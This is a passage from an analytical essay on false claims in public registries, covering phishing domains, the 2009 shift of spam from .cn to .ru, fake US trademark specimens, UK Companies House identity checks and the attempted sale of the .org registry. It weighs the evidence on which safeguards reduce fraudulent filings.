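The study's abstract links the 49 percent figure to any cut in fees, but in the regression that figure applies to discounts. The association with a lower registration price was much smaller.

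These are associations, and registrars that run strict checks may differ from the others in ways the model leaves out. For example, registrars that offered free security certificates had 81 percent fewer phishing names. A free certificate ought to help a phisher, so this result probably reflects other differences between registrars.

A strict registrar might also have fewer phishing names because it sells fewer names of every kind. To allow for this, Nosyk and colleagues compared the phishing names with about 15,400 legitimate ones. Restrictions lowered the odds that a name was malicious by about 19 percent, and each dollar of discount raised them by 1.3 percent. Registration price made no significant difference. These smaller figures better indicate whether a safeguard deters criminals more than honest customers.

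The finding on removal speed fits how phishing works, since criminals can collect enough passwords in an hour. But the study couldn't test slow removal properly, because it left out every name that stayed up for more than a month, and the names the team did not report to registrars lasted an average of only 61 minutes after appearing on a list. The results may not carry over to trademark squatting. A squatter who hopes to sell a name to its rightful owner can wait for years, so quick removal might matter more and an email check less.

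### When spammers left .cn

A registry that tightens its rules may only send abuse elsewhere. For much of 2007 and 2008, China's registry sold .cn names for one yuan, about 12 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought large numbers of them to use in emails. On December 14, 2009, the registry began to require paper identity documents and restricted registrations by individuals and through foreign registrars. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

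Spammers all but stopped registering .cn names, although the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus had doubted that the paperwork would help, because buyers had a week to correct suspect documents and criminals usually abandon a name within days. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, followed the names in several spam feeds and checked the registration dates of a sample of 1,000. Spammers registered more Russian .ru names as their .cn registrations disappeared, and by mid-January 2010 .ru registrations had reached the earlier .cn level. Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010) reported the same shift at the time.

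Spammers went on using .cn names in their emails for about six weeks, probably ones they had already registered, and then switched to .ru within a single week. The total volume of spam did not change. Because the price and the paperwork changed together, it is unclear from this case which of them drove spammers away.

Liu and colleagues also studied eNom, a large registrar that agreed in September 2010 to shut down illegal online pharmacies. eNom had sold 1,223 of the pharmacy names in their sample, and it froze 825 of them. The owners moved another 151 to other registrars, including 100 to a single registrar within three days. So this intervention did take some names away from the spammers, but eNom had sold only 9 percent of the pharmacy names in the full sample.

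The Danish result may also reflect displacement. The counts show that scam shops left .dk, but not whether the same people reopened under .com or .shop. Danish shoppers may still have gained if they trust .dk addresses more than others and scammers can no longer use them.

Liu and colleagues concluded that stricter registration would have to apply worldwide, through ICANN. That approach worked against tasting, which depended on a refund that ICANN could regulate. But ICANN's contracts on abuse don't cover country-code domains, so it could not have imposed the same checks on .cn and .ru.

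## US trademarks and UK companies: two registries that began to check

Governments run the US trademark and UK company registries, so both can back their rules with law, whereas ICANN has only contracts. Both still accepted many false entries before they tightened their checks. The USPTO examined every trademark application but often accepted faked evidence, while Companies House, the UK's company register, hardly examined its filings.

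### Proof that a mark is in use

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who makes a product. American law reserves registration for marks that a business uses, to stop people from stockpiling names. Most applicants therefore have to send the USPTO a specimen, usually a photograph of the mark on the goods. An applicant who only intends to use a mark can send the specimen later, and some owners of foreign registrations can register without one.

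If an examiner approves the application, the office publishes the mark, and anyone who expects to be harmed has 30 days to oppose it. Registration then gives the owner a presumption of ownership and priority nationwide. Amazon also favours sellers with registered marks when it lists products and handles complaints about competitors, so a registration can be worth having even if no customer has ever seen the mark.

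Photographs submitted as proof of use are easy to fake, and Beebe and Fromer (2020), in *Fake Trademark Specimens*, measured how often applicants from China did so. They drew a random sample of 365 from the 6,752 applications of 2017 that came from China, covered only clothing and claimed actual use. They examined every specimen for signs of fraud, such as traces of digital editing, a price in yuan, or a match in Google's reverse image search with another company's product. One applicant had hung its own tag on a garment with CHANEL printed along the sleeves. Another misspelled its own mark, Cycling Stars, as "Cyling Stars" and still got the registration.

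Of the signs they treated as strong evidence of fraud, the most common was a mark made of unpronounceable letters, such as KJAHSLK. Some honest Amazon sellers use names like that, so Beebe and Fromer also gave results that ignore this sign:

| | All main warning signs | Ignoring nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious applications, out of 365 | 244 (66.9%) | 145 (39.7%) |
| Of these, published | 146 (59.8%) | 65 (44.8%) |
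| Of these, registered | 95 (38.9%) | 35 (24.1%) |

The right-hand column is safer to rely on. The two researchers still judged photographs without confirmation from the applicants, though they would also have missed any fake that looked real. The USPTO itself refused 49 of the 365 applications because of altered images.

Beebe and Fromer also estimated that about 14 percent of all use-based applications in 2017 were fraudulent, assuming that clothing applications from China were typical of other applications from China. The estimate is probably too high, since they had picked applications covering a single class of goods partly because these are cheap to file and so likely to attract fraud.

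Some regional governments in China paid about $800 for each US registration, while an application cost less than $300. If 38.9 percent of suspicious applications succeeded, the average subsidy was about $311 per application, barely more than the fee. At 24.1 percent it was $193, which may not have covered the fee. On these figures, people who filed only for the subsidy had thin margins, and a small increase in cost should have deterred many of them.

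### A lawyer, a higher fee and a verified account

Since August 2019, trademark applicants based abroad have had to use a lawyer licensed in the United States. At the start of 2021 the USPTO raised its application fees. Applications from China rose sharply just before each change and dropped just after it. In the month after the fee rise they fell by more than 30,000, while applications from the United States and other countries barely changed.

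This fits the thin margins, but part of the fall came from people who had hurried to file before the price went up. Chinese regional governments have also withdrawn most of the subsidies. In mid-2022 applicants from China were still filing about 10,000 applications a month, more than twice the 2017 average. Many of them were legitimate sellers, since Chinese businesses had become a large part of Amazon's American market, so the totals don't measure how much fraud remained.

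According to a presentation by USPTO (2025), foreign filing firms get around the lawyer rule by paying American lawyers for the use of their credentials and then filing thousands of applications under them. The USPTO also requires everyone who files electronically to open an account and verify their identity, but this identifies only the person who submits the application, who may work for a firm that the applicant has never met.

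### Cancelling marks that no one uses

Until recently, removing a false registration was expensive. Beebe and Fromer cite a study that puts the average cost of opposing a mark at $100,000 to $325,000, and cancelling one after registration resembles a lawsuit. In Home It v. Wen (2020), a New York company had to go to federal court against a registrant in China who had used a photograph of the company's own product as a specimen.

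The Trademark Modernization Act of 2020 created two cheaper procedures, which opened in December 2021. Expungement removes goods from a registration if the owner never used the mark on them. Reexamination removes goods if the owner wasn't yet using the mark on them by the date they had sworn to. Anyone can file a petition for $400 with evidence of non-use, and the USPTO can also start a case itself. The owner must then prove use or lose the registration for those goods. The office decides on the documents, without a trial.

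The USPTO's public dockets list 1,528 of these cases up to early September 2024, about two-thirds of them started by the office itself. Almost every finished case ended in full or partial cancellation, usually because the owner never replied. But outsiders had filed only about 520 petitions in nearly three years, while the office was receiving about 50,000 new applications a month. Challenging a false entry cost $400, more than the $250 for the cheapest application. A successful petitioner also frees the name for its competitors, much as a company that defeats a weak patent helps its rivals.

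The USPTO has more reason than any one business to clean up the register, and it can do so in bulk. Some filing firms build specimen farms, fake online shops that exist only to supply pictures of marks in use. Once the USPTO finds such a site, it can open a case against every mark shown there. It announced that it had cancelled 50,000 unused goods and services this way, and in September 2026 *Celebrating 100k unused goods and services canceled from trademark registrations* (2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000, more than double the figure just over a year before. One registration can list dozens of goods, so far fewer registrations were affected.

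Random audits give a better idea of how many unsupported claims remain. In a pilot that began in 2012, the USPTO asked 500 owners who had recently renewed their claims to prove use. Half could not prove it for at least one item on their list, and 16 percent lost the registration entirely. A permanent audit had checked more than 29,000 registrations by the end of 2023. About half of the owners had to delete at least one item, and about 13 percent lost the registration. The permanent audit covers only registrations with several kinds of goods, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but there is little sign of improvement. Many of these owners probably weren't committing fraud either, since a company that stops selling hats may forget to take them off its list.

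### Terminating 52,000 filings at once

The USPTO can also act against the firm behind the filings. In January 2022 it sanctioned a group of low-cost filing websites over more than 5,500 invalid applications (USPTO, 2022). On August 6, 2025 it terminated over 52,000 applications and registrations linked to one foreign firm. According to USPTO, the firm had misused American lawyers' credentials, faked their signatures and submitted fake specimens. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney identifies the foreign firm as Seller Growth, a Shenzhen group, in *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications And Registrations* (2025). Most of the filings had probably already passed examination, since the order that preceded the termination put about 42,000 registration decisions in doubt, according to China IP Law Update's *USPTO Show Cause Order to Cancel More Than 40,000 China-Originated Trademark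 Registrations*.

In January 2026 the office threatened to sanction another Shenzhen firm over 19,000 submissions, as Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026) reported. By May it had issued 11 orders in six months, aimed at about 10,500 filings, according to USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026). These totals depend mostly on the size of the firms the office catches, so the smaller number does not mean that fraud was falling.

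The US trademark office can void thousands of filings in one order because it only has to show that the firm submitting them signed papers it had no right to sign, not that each mark is unused. The drawback is that a shopkeeper who really sells under a mark also loses the filing. The websites sanctioned in 2022 had defrauded their own customers as well as the office, and the office terminated those customers' applications too.

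Some evidence suggests that fraud continues in new forms. Filers who once edited photographs now build fake shops, and filers who need an American lawyer rent one. The share of applications based on an intention to use a mark, which need no specimen at first, has also risen over the past two years. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* attribute this to AI tools and to lawyers who file in bulk, hoping some applications succeed, neither of which need involve fraud. These applicants must still send a specimen before they can register, so a fraudulent filer who takes this route only delays having to fake one.

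### How Donald Duck became a director

A UK company is a legal person separate from its owners, so it can open a bank account, borrow and sign contracts, and its owners normally don't have to pay its debts. Lenders and suppliers use the public register to find out who is behind a company. The register is partly a benefit registry, since an entry makes a business look real, and partly a duty registry, since companies must disclose their directors, accounts and owners.

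For most of its history Companies House took both kinds of statement on trust. Companies House (2025) admits that company registration had "few formal checks" on who was behind a business. The registrar recorded documents that were complete and in the proper form, and had little power to refuse one just because it looked false, so Companies House was a recording office in Arruñada's terms.

People could therefore register directors with names like Donald Duck, according to the Swedish news report *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (Colliander, 2026). Using a real stranger's name or address did more harm, because letters meant for the company, including any from its creditors, went to someone who had never heard of it. Fraudsters also copied existing businesses. Companies House removed nearly 1,000 fraudulent "clones" of restaurant companies, according to its *Making identity verification simple, secure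 and trusted*.

### What the 2023 Act changed

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar power to question filings, ask for evidence, reject documents and remove false information. Companies House began using these powers in March 2024. Credit Connect's *Report highlights Companies House register reform profgress* reports that it has since removed 151,000 company addresses from the register, and presents the removals as protection for people whose addresses others had used.

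Identity verification became compulsory on November 18, 2025 for directors, members of limited liability partnerships and people with significant control (the official term for those who own or control a company). They prove who they are with photo identification, through the government's online login or an authorized firm such as an accountant. Companies House then gives each person a code that links them to their companies.

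A new director must verify their identity before taking up the post, and a new controller has 14 days to do so. Existing directors had to verify when their company's next annual confirmation statement fell due, which spread the work over 12 months. A company can't file that statement until all its directors have verified, so if one forgets or is unable to, the filing is late and anyone can see that.

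Geary (2026) warned in *Millions of directors still unverified* that only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of controllers had verified their identities by the end of June 2026. These figures made compliance look worse than it was, because just over 60 percent of the transition year had passed and many people's deadlines had not arrived. Salvador (2026) reported in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that by November 11, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements linked to their statement, and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

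Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) adds that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 wrong addresses for controllers. It gives no count of fictitious directors. Some of the corrections must concern misspelled names or old details rather than fraud, so they are better evidence that the register has fewer errors than that it has less fraud.

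### The companies that went quiet

A more direct clue to the number of false directors comes from companies that stopped filing. Shareflo, a company that sells software for managing shares, compared late statements before and after the checks began. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* covers more than 3 million active private companies and narrows them down in steps:

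| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Seriously overdue on September 1, 2026, but not a year earlier | 52,397 |
| Still overdue on September 19 | 38,996 |
| Of these, at least one director with no sign of having verified | 33,675 |

That is about 1 percent of the companies studied. Shareflo suggests that many of these directors can't prove their identity because they are not who they claim to be. The timing supports this, since short delays rose only modestly while delays of one to twelve months rose sharply. But the same pattern would appear if owners had abandoned their companies, moved abroad or ignored the reminders. The 33,675 is therefore best read as a count of companies worth investigating. It also leaves out companies that replaced a false director with a real person before the deadline.

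Enforcement has been light so far. Courts convicted 360 directors of filing offences in the first quarter of 2026, and 23 received bans totalling 70 years (Young, 2026, *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says*). The first prosecutions over identity verification came in September, when a London court fined three directors (Young, 2026, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*). Companies House plans to put a public note on the record of people who miss the deadline, which may work better than a few fines because banks and suppliers will see it. It also joined the National Fraud Database in September (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database*).

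Most honest directors need only a few minutes to verify their identity, and they do it once. If it takes ten minutes on average, six to seven million people will have spent 1 million to 1.2 million hours on it. The government cites an estimate that a fully verified register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year. If that is even roughly right, the benefit would quickly exceed the value of the time spent. In a Companies House survey, 86 percent of customers found the process straightforward. The other 14 percent may include the people who matter most here, those without a passport or driving licence.

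Two gaps remained during the transition year. People who filed documents for a company did not have to prove their identity. Companies House's *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026) says that check will start in November 2026 at the earliest. When one company controls another, an officer of the controlling company will have to verify their identity, but this rule was left for a later date, according to *Companies House reform*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A fraudster could exploit the second gap by naming a company instead of a person as the controller.

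### A real person can make a false statement

Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) promises that the checks will keep fictional and dead people off the register. They should do that well. A stranger's name is also much harder to use now, because the fraudster would need the stranger's documents. But an identity check tests only one part of each entry:

| Entry | What an identity check can establish | What it leaves open |
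|---|---|---|
| US trademark application | Who holds the account that filed it | Whether anyone sells goods under the mark |
| UK director | That the director is a real person | Whether that person runs the company |
| UK controller | That the controller is a real person | Whether someone else gives the orders |
| UK company accounts | Nothing about the figures | Whether they are true |

People who want to stay hidden can pay someone else to pass the check. Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live* reports that people were accepting £500 to become "ghost directors". Graham Barrow, an expert on financial fraud, said there had already been a significant increase in British people fronting companies that others control from abroad. A ghost director passes the identity check under their own name, but the entry is still false about who controls the company,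 which is what a lender cares about most.

In the earlier model, the £500 adds to the filing cost c. That is trivial to someone who expects to steal £50,000 through one company, but it matters to someone who registers 1,000 companies in the hope that a few will be useful, because 1,000 ghosts would cost £500,000. Using one ghost for many companies would save money, but each verified person now has a single code, so Companies House can see when one person runs 200 unrelated businesses. Verification also raises q, the chance of punishment, though the police can find the ghost and not the employer.

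Barrow's remark is the nearest thing to evidence of displacement in the UK, and it describes a change of method within the same register. It is one expert's impression from the time the rules took effect, and no count supports it. We still don't know whether fraudsters have started registering companies in other countries instead, or whether the scam shops that left .dk after Denmark's identity checks moved elsewhere.

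Different kinds of statements usually need different evidence to verify. A trademark specimen can be easy to check by searching for matching pictures. Beebe and Fromer found that 46 of their 365 applications had a specimen that matched another company's product online or a specimen already filed for a different mark. In two of the cases they describe, the examiner had spotted the editing but missed the matching picture. That search would not catch a specimen farm, so an examiner would have to look at the shop itself or try to buy something from it. Finding out who really controls a company is harder, because the evidence lies in bank records and private agreements that neither the ghost nor the employer has any reason to file.

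## Capture and the attempted sale of the .org registry

Strict checks on entries do not help much if a registry's rules come to favour some of the people it records. This is called capture, and it is harder to prove than a false entry.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler attacked the idea that governments regulate industries simply to protect the public. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". For example, an established firm may welcome rules that keep competitors out. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

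Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. The trouble is that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, take this objection from the economist Roger Noll and ask for more evidence. Someone who alleges capture should:

- define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong
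- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

A motive is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a son who argued bitterly with his father a few days before the father was murdered. The police should look into the son, but the argument doesn't prove that he did it.

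This standard will miss some real capture, since companies seldom leave a record of their attempts to influence a regulator. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think people currently see capture too often. There is some evidence that the accusation depends on who makes it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examines 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when everyone used the same definition.

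Stigler had in mind industries that acquire rules, but an industry can also get rules weakened or removed. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and critics of the .org registry had reason to suspect this kind.

### The price cap disappears

Charities and other noncommercial groups are the best-known users of .org, one of the oldest domain endings. When ICANN looked for a new operator in 2002, it wanted a registry fee "as low as feasible consistent with the maintenance of good-quality service". It chose the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the development of the internet. The society set up a second nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to run .org. In 2018 PIR took in nearly $95 million and passed more than $48 million of it to the Internet Society.

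ICANN's contract with PIR capped the wholesale price that registrars pay at $8.25 in 2013 and let the cap rise by 10 percent a year. The contract expired in June 2019. ICANN's staff proposed replacing it with the standard contract for more than 1,200 newer domain endings, which has no price cap. They argued that competition from those endings would hold prices down. According to BTW Media (2026), the new contract kept some protection, since PIR generally had to give 180 days' notice before raising renewal prices, and customers could renew at the old price for up to ten years before an increase took effect.

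IP Twins' *ORG* (2020) puts the public comments at 3,252 against the change and 6 in favour. Many of the comments came from an online template that the Internet Commerce Association, the domain investors' group, had supplied, so the total overstates how many people had thought about the question. But the main objection was a good one. A charity that has used the same address for years would have to change its email, its printed material and every link to its site to switch to another ending, so the thousand alternatives do little to restrain the price it pays.

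ICANN signed the new contract on June 30, 2019. Namecheap, a large registrar, challenged it through independent review, a form of arbitration under ICANN's bylaws. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022) found that ICANN had broken those bylaws. The negotiations had taken place mostly by telephone, the board had discussed the matter in closed workshops without minutes, and the staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board. But the panel did not hold that .org needed a price cap, and it could only recommend remedies.

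In November 2024 ICANN's board formally considered a price cap and kept the .org contract without one. *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* (Murphy, 2025) reports that a California court refused to force ICANN into price talks. Namecheap dropped a second review that November.

### The offer from Ethos Capital

On November 13, 2019, four and a half months after the cap ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). PIR would become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay, and the Internet Society would receive a $1 billion endowment in place of its yearly income from PIR.

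There were more than 10.5 million .org names, so each dollar added to the price would bring in about $10.5 million a year if no registrants left. PIR's income in 2018 works out at roughly $9 a name. By 2019 the old cap would have allowed about $14.60. PIR had therefore charged much less than it could, and a new owner with a loan to repay might have raised the price even with the cap in place.

The first letter of concern reached ICANN two days after the announcement, and more than 30 letters followed. Many people objected that investors would expect a profit from nonprofits. Others worried that a new owner might give in to pressure to suspend controversial websites, or sell data about their owners. Marc Rotenberg, a founding board member of PIR, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020).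 (Rotenberg was then president of EPIC, a privacy group.)

PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN routinely gives this consent, according to Clarivate. But ICANN is a nonprofit registered in California, so it is supervised by the state's attorney general, then Xavier Becerra. In January 2020 Becerra's office sent ICANN 35 questions, some about the removal of the price cap, according to The NonProfit Times' *California AG Questioning The Sale of .ORG*. On April 15 he urged ICANN to refuse, objecting in a letter quoted by Gizmodo that the whole purpose of Ethos was to make money from the nonprofits that use .org.

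### The case for the sale

PIR and Ethos proposed to write several promises into PIR's contract with ICANN so that ICANN could enforce them. A formula would limit price increases until June 2027. A new Stewardship Council could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and on the use of registrants' data. PIR would also set up a fund for the .org community and publish a yearly report. Ethos expected to keep PIR's managers and stay invested for ten years.

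After the sale, the Internet Society would no longer have depended on one business for much of its money. Commercial companies already ran many other domain endings, and one of them, VeriSign, had run .org until 2003.

On price, this offer was better for .org registrants than the existing 2019 contract, which set no limit. When ICANN refused the sale, it left registrants relying on PIR's good intentions to keep prices down.

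ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) set out the board's doubts about the rest of the deal. PIR's own board would approve the members of the Stewardship Council, so the council "could become captured by or beholden to" the new owners. Nothing bound Ethos to stay for ten years. The loan served the financial interests of the Internet Society and the investors, but PIR would have to repay it. PIR would not disclose each investor's exact share. ICANN would have to enforce promises that PIR had so far kept because of its own mission and structure. These are strong objections to how the new PIR would have been governed, and they would have applied even if Ethos had kept every promise on price.

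What happened to prices afterwards offers a rough comparison. ICANN removed the caps on .org and .info at the same time, and a for-profit company, Identity Digital, now runs .info. The prices come from Murphy (2026), in *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*, except for the .org figure, which is the estimate above:

| | .org (nonprofit) | .info (for-profit) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price in 2019 | About $9 | $10.84 |
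| Wholesale price in February 2026 | No increase | $19 |
| Limit in 2026 under the old cap | About $28 | About $28 |

The .info price rose by 75 percent but stayed well below the old cap, so removing the cap doesn't explain the rise. The owner's aims may matter more, though two registries are weak evidence for this.

The same comparison weakens the economic study behind the board's 2024 decision. ICANN's *Minutes* (2024) summarize the study, by Gregory Leonard, an economist ICANN had hired. He concluded that neither registry had lasting power to overcharge, partly because the .org price had not risen in four years. But he also noted that a large increase would go against PIR's stated goals as a nonprofit. If PIR was holding back for that reason, its steady price is weak evidence of what a different owner could charge.

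### What stopped the sale

ICANN's board refused consent on April 30, 2020. The consent clause gave it the legal power to refuse, but it is less clear why it used that power.

ICANN says Becerra's letter was one factor in its decision and did not determine the outcome alone. It had been questioning PIR since December, and its board had held about 30 briefings on the sale, so it was probably never going to approve the deal as a formality. But the letter arrived two days before a planned decision, which ICANN then postponed to May 4. Becerra had also promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits, and ICANN would have found it risky to defy the official who supervised it. Most likely, the board had real doubts and the letter made consent too dangerous. ICANN's consent might not have been enough anyway, because Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had not approved PIR's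 conversion to a for-profit company.

Ethos complained that the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent with broad industry implications". ICANN had already limited its reasons to .org and its history, and had said that it was not passing judgment on for-profit operators or private equity.

### Whether it was capture

The removal of the price cap meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. ICANN's 2002 criteria supply a definition of the public interest, which is cheap and reliable service for noncommercial groups, and the new contract gave up a protection that served it. Someone could argue that competition serves that interest better than a cap did, but evidence can settle that dispute.

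Evidence about the intent and cause of the price cap's removal is missing. ICANN attributes the proposal to its own staff, and telephone negotiations left little record of what PIR asked for. The later attempted sale shows that PIR's parent, the Internet Society, stood to gain from a contract without a cap, but that motive doesn't show that either organization brought about the change.

The attempted sale is an odd fit for the usual account of capture, in which an industry sways its regulator, or filers sway a registry, in their own favor. A buyer proposed to acquire the .org registry outright, and the filers, the people who hold .org names, would have lost out. ICANN, the regulator, refused the sale, so policy did not change.

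If ICANN had agreed to the sale, the buyer's intent and action would have been easy to show, because Ethos had signed a deal and campaigned for consent. But for capture, Carpenter and Moss also require that policy move away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly". Whether that happened would have depended on what Ethos did after the sale, especially once the price formula expired in 2027. The attempted sale is therefore better evidence of how a registry could be captured than of actual capture.

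### Four routes to capture

A registry can drift toward the interests of its filers without anyone buying it, for example when its income rises with the number of entries. Domain registries charge a wholesale fee for each name, and registrars add their own margin. ICANN collects fees from both, and much of its income also grows with the number of names, so all three earn something from a name that a criminal buys.

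*Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consulting firm Interisle, estimates how many such names there are. Customers registered nearly 85 million new names under the generic endings in 2025, and by mid-May 2026 security blocklists included 8.5 million of them, or 10 percent. Interisle added names it expected to be listed later and names that seemed to belong to the same buyers, which raised the total to 16.8 million, or 20 percent. About half of the higher figure is therefore projection, and even the lower one depends on the accuracy of the blocklists, which record suspicions, not court findings.

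In a talk published in *Interisle Study Presented to ICANN Government Advisory Committee* (Piscitello, 2026), Interisle's Karen Rose said that five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names and that 88 percent of registrations at one registrar were malicious. Rose argued that registrars depend on volume because their margins are so thin, which can make it "commercially rational" to tolerate abuse when no rule requires them to prevent it. Interisle estimates that a registrar with an average mix of customers would lose a fifth of its new sales if it turned away all the criminals.

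This is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show, as Carpenter and Moss's standard would require, that registries and registrars used their influence to keep stricter duties out of ICANN's contracts. The motive isn't decisive, since Interisle found that some registries and registrars grew in 2025 without attracting much abuse.

A second route to capture is privileged access for large filers. YouTube's Content ID, for example, protects major labels' music better than independent labels' music.

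Filers can also help shape the rules, as when groups representing patent owners pressed the Trump administration to finish a rule limiting challenges to patents. ICANN's board includes people who work for registry operators, and when it voted on the price caps in 2024, one director and one non-voting member recused themselves for that reason. Recusal keeps members with a conflict out of the vote, but it cannot undo any influence they had on colleagues beforehand.

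The last route to capture is dependence on filers for information. During the .org review, most of what ICANN knew about the deal came from PIR, which marked many of its answers confidential, so outsiders could not check them. ICANN could treat the remaining gaps as a reason to refuse, because PIR needed its consent. Until 2024, Companies House had little power to refuse filings on such grounds.

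## Which safeguards reduced false claims

The largest measured fall in abuse at any of these registries followed a charge of at least $6.75 on domain names that registrars returned for a refund. Several other safeguards exposed thousands of false entries, but there is much less evidence that people filed fewer as a result.

| Safeguard | Where tried | Kind of evidence | Measured effect | Who bore the cost | What it missed |
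|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limits | .com and other generic domain names | Before-and-after count | Returned names fell by 99.7% | Registrars that returned names in bulk | Squatters, who keep their names |
| Filing fees | US trademarks, domain names | Before-and-after count, regression | Trademark applications from China fell by over 30,000 in a month; phishing names were more common where registrars gave discounts | Every filer | Filers who rushed in first, and claims worth more than the fee |
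| Identity checks | .dk names, UK companies | Before-and-after count, regression | Suspected scam shops under .dk fell from 3,075 to 51 | Every filer, especially people without standard documents | Real people who front for others |
| Restricted access | YouTube's copyright tools | Office statistics | Probable false claims were at most 0.96% of requests through restricted tools, against 6.17% through the open form | Small rightsholders | Fraud through an approved intermediary |
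| Cheap challenges | US trademarks | Office statistics | 608 petitions led to 243 full or partial cancellations | Challengers | Entries that no one noticed |
| Expert review after the grant | US patents | Office statistics | 61% of final decisions cancelled every claim at issue | Challengers and patent owners | Patents whose owners settle for less than a review costs |
| Random audits | US trademarks | Office statistics | Owners deleted something from 48% of audited registrations | Trademark owners | Registrations with few goods |
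| Penalties | Copyright notices, US trademarks | Office statistics on removals, none on deterrence | Over 52,000 trademark filings terminated at once | Victims who sue, and customers of sanctioned firms | Filers with false names |
| Publication of filings | Copyright notices, trademarks, UK companies | None | None | People whose details appear | False entries that no one looks up |

The figures for refund limits, fees and identity checks measure the drop in filings or suspected fakes. Those for challenges, reviews and audits measure the number of bad entries found, which can rise because checking improved or because false claims increased.

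### Why changes at the point of filing stand out

In the earlier model, a false claim is profitable when pB, the chance that it stands times the gain, exceeds the filing cost c plus the expected penalty qF. Every filer pays c immediately, whether or not anyone detects a false claim. After filing, the registry can lower p or raise q only if someone notices the claim, and most false claims are too small for anyone to look for.

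A charge removes the claims worth less than the charge and leaves the rest. The figures in *AGP Limits Policy* (2011), ICANN's last report on the refund rules, fit this. In March 2009, nine months into the 20-cent charge, registrars returned 2.9 million names, slightly more than in the charge's first month. After the full-price charge began in April, returns stayed at around 65,000 a month for nearly two years, so tasters evidently found no way round it.

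The charge also has to cover every registry that offers the same service. Before ICANN acted, the .org registry began charging registrars that returned more than 90 percent of the names they registered. The registry said this cut returns from 2.4 million to 152,700 in a month, according to eWeek. But registrars still returned 15.7 million .com names in June 2008, so the fee reduced tasting in .org but did not end it in .com.

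Identity checks raise c a little, because they take time, and raise q, because the registry knows whom to pursue. They also stop invented people from filing. The Danish count suggests a large effect, but it is easy to overstate the effect from the British figures. Sumsub (2025), which sells identity checks, cites *The Times* for a fall in new UK companies from 18,199 in the week before the checks began to fewer than 13,000 in each of the five weeks before Christmas. Sumsub takes the drop as a sign that many earlier companies were fraudulent.

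Figures for the next quarter suggest a much smaller effect. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026) counts 204,612 new companies, about 15,700 a week and only 3 percent fewer than a year earlier. Most of the December drop therefore probably came from people who had hurried to register before the deadline, and perhaps from the season. Even the 3 percent fall may not reflect less fraud, since Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) lists a rise in incorporation fees on February 1 among the changes that affect the counts. The National Audit Office is still working on an independent evaluation, *Reforms to Companies House*.

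### Most of the good numbers come from domain names

On this evidence, charges on bulk filing rank first and identity checks second. Restricted access, reviews and audits come some way behind, and there is little evidence that penalties or publication reduce false filing by themselves. This ranking depends both on how well each safeguard worked and on how well people could measure its effect.

Domain names are unusually easy to measure. Registries log every registration and return, names sell by the million at similar prices, and a researcher can visit the website behind each one. Nobody can count false claims to own songs that way. The refund result is the best in the table, but tasters made no false statement about the names they returned, and ICANN stopped them by changing a price. A fee is much less certain to work as well against a filer who lies once about something valuable.

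Publishing filings may also deserve to rank higher than it does here. No one has measured whether it deters false filing, but Urban and colleagues could not have examined takedown notices without the Lumen archive, and Beebe and Fromer relied on the USPTO's public files.

Trademark audits offer a rough test of whether requiring proof at registration reduces false claims. According to USPTO's *Post registration audit program statistics*, owners deleted goods or services from 43 percent of audited registrations based on actual use in the United States, for which they had sent a specimen showing that use. They did so for 64 to 67 percent of audited registrations based on a foreign or international registration, for which they had not needed to show any American use. Foreign companies may sell fewer of their listed products in the United States, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the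 gap suggests that requiring a specimen can help even though many filers cheat.

### Challenges need someone who notices and can pay

A challenge lowers p only if someone notices the claim, contests it and wins. If n, a and w are the chances of these three steps, then

p = 1 − n × a × w

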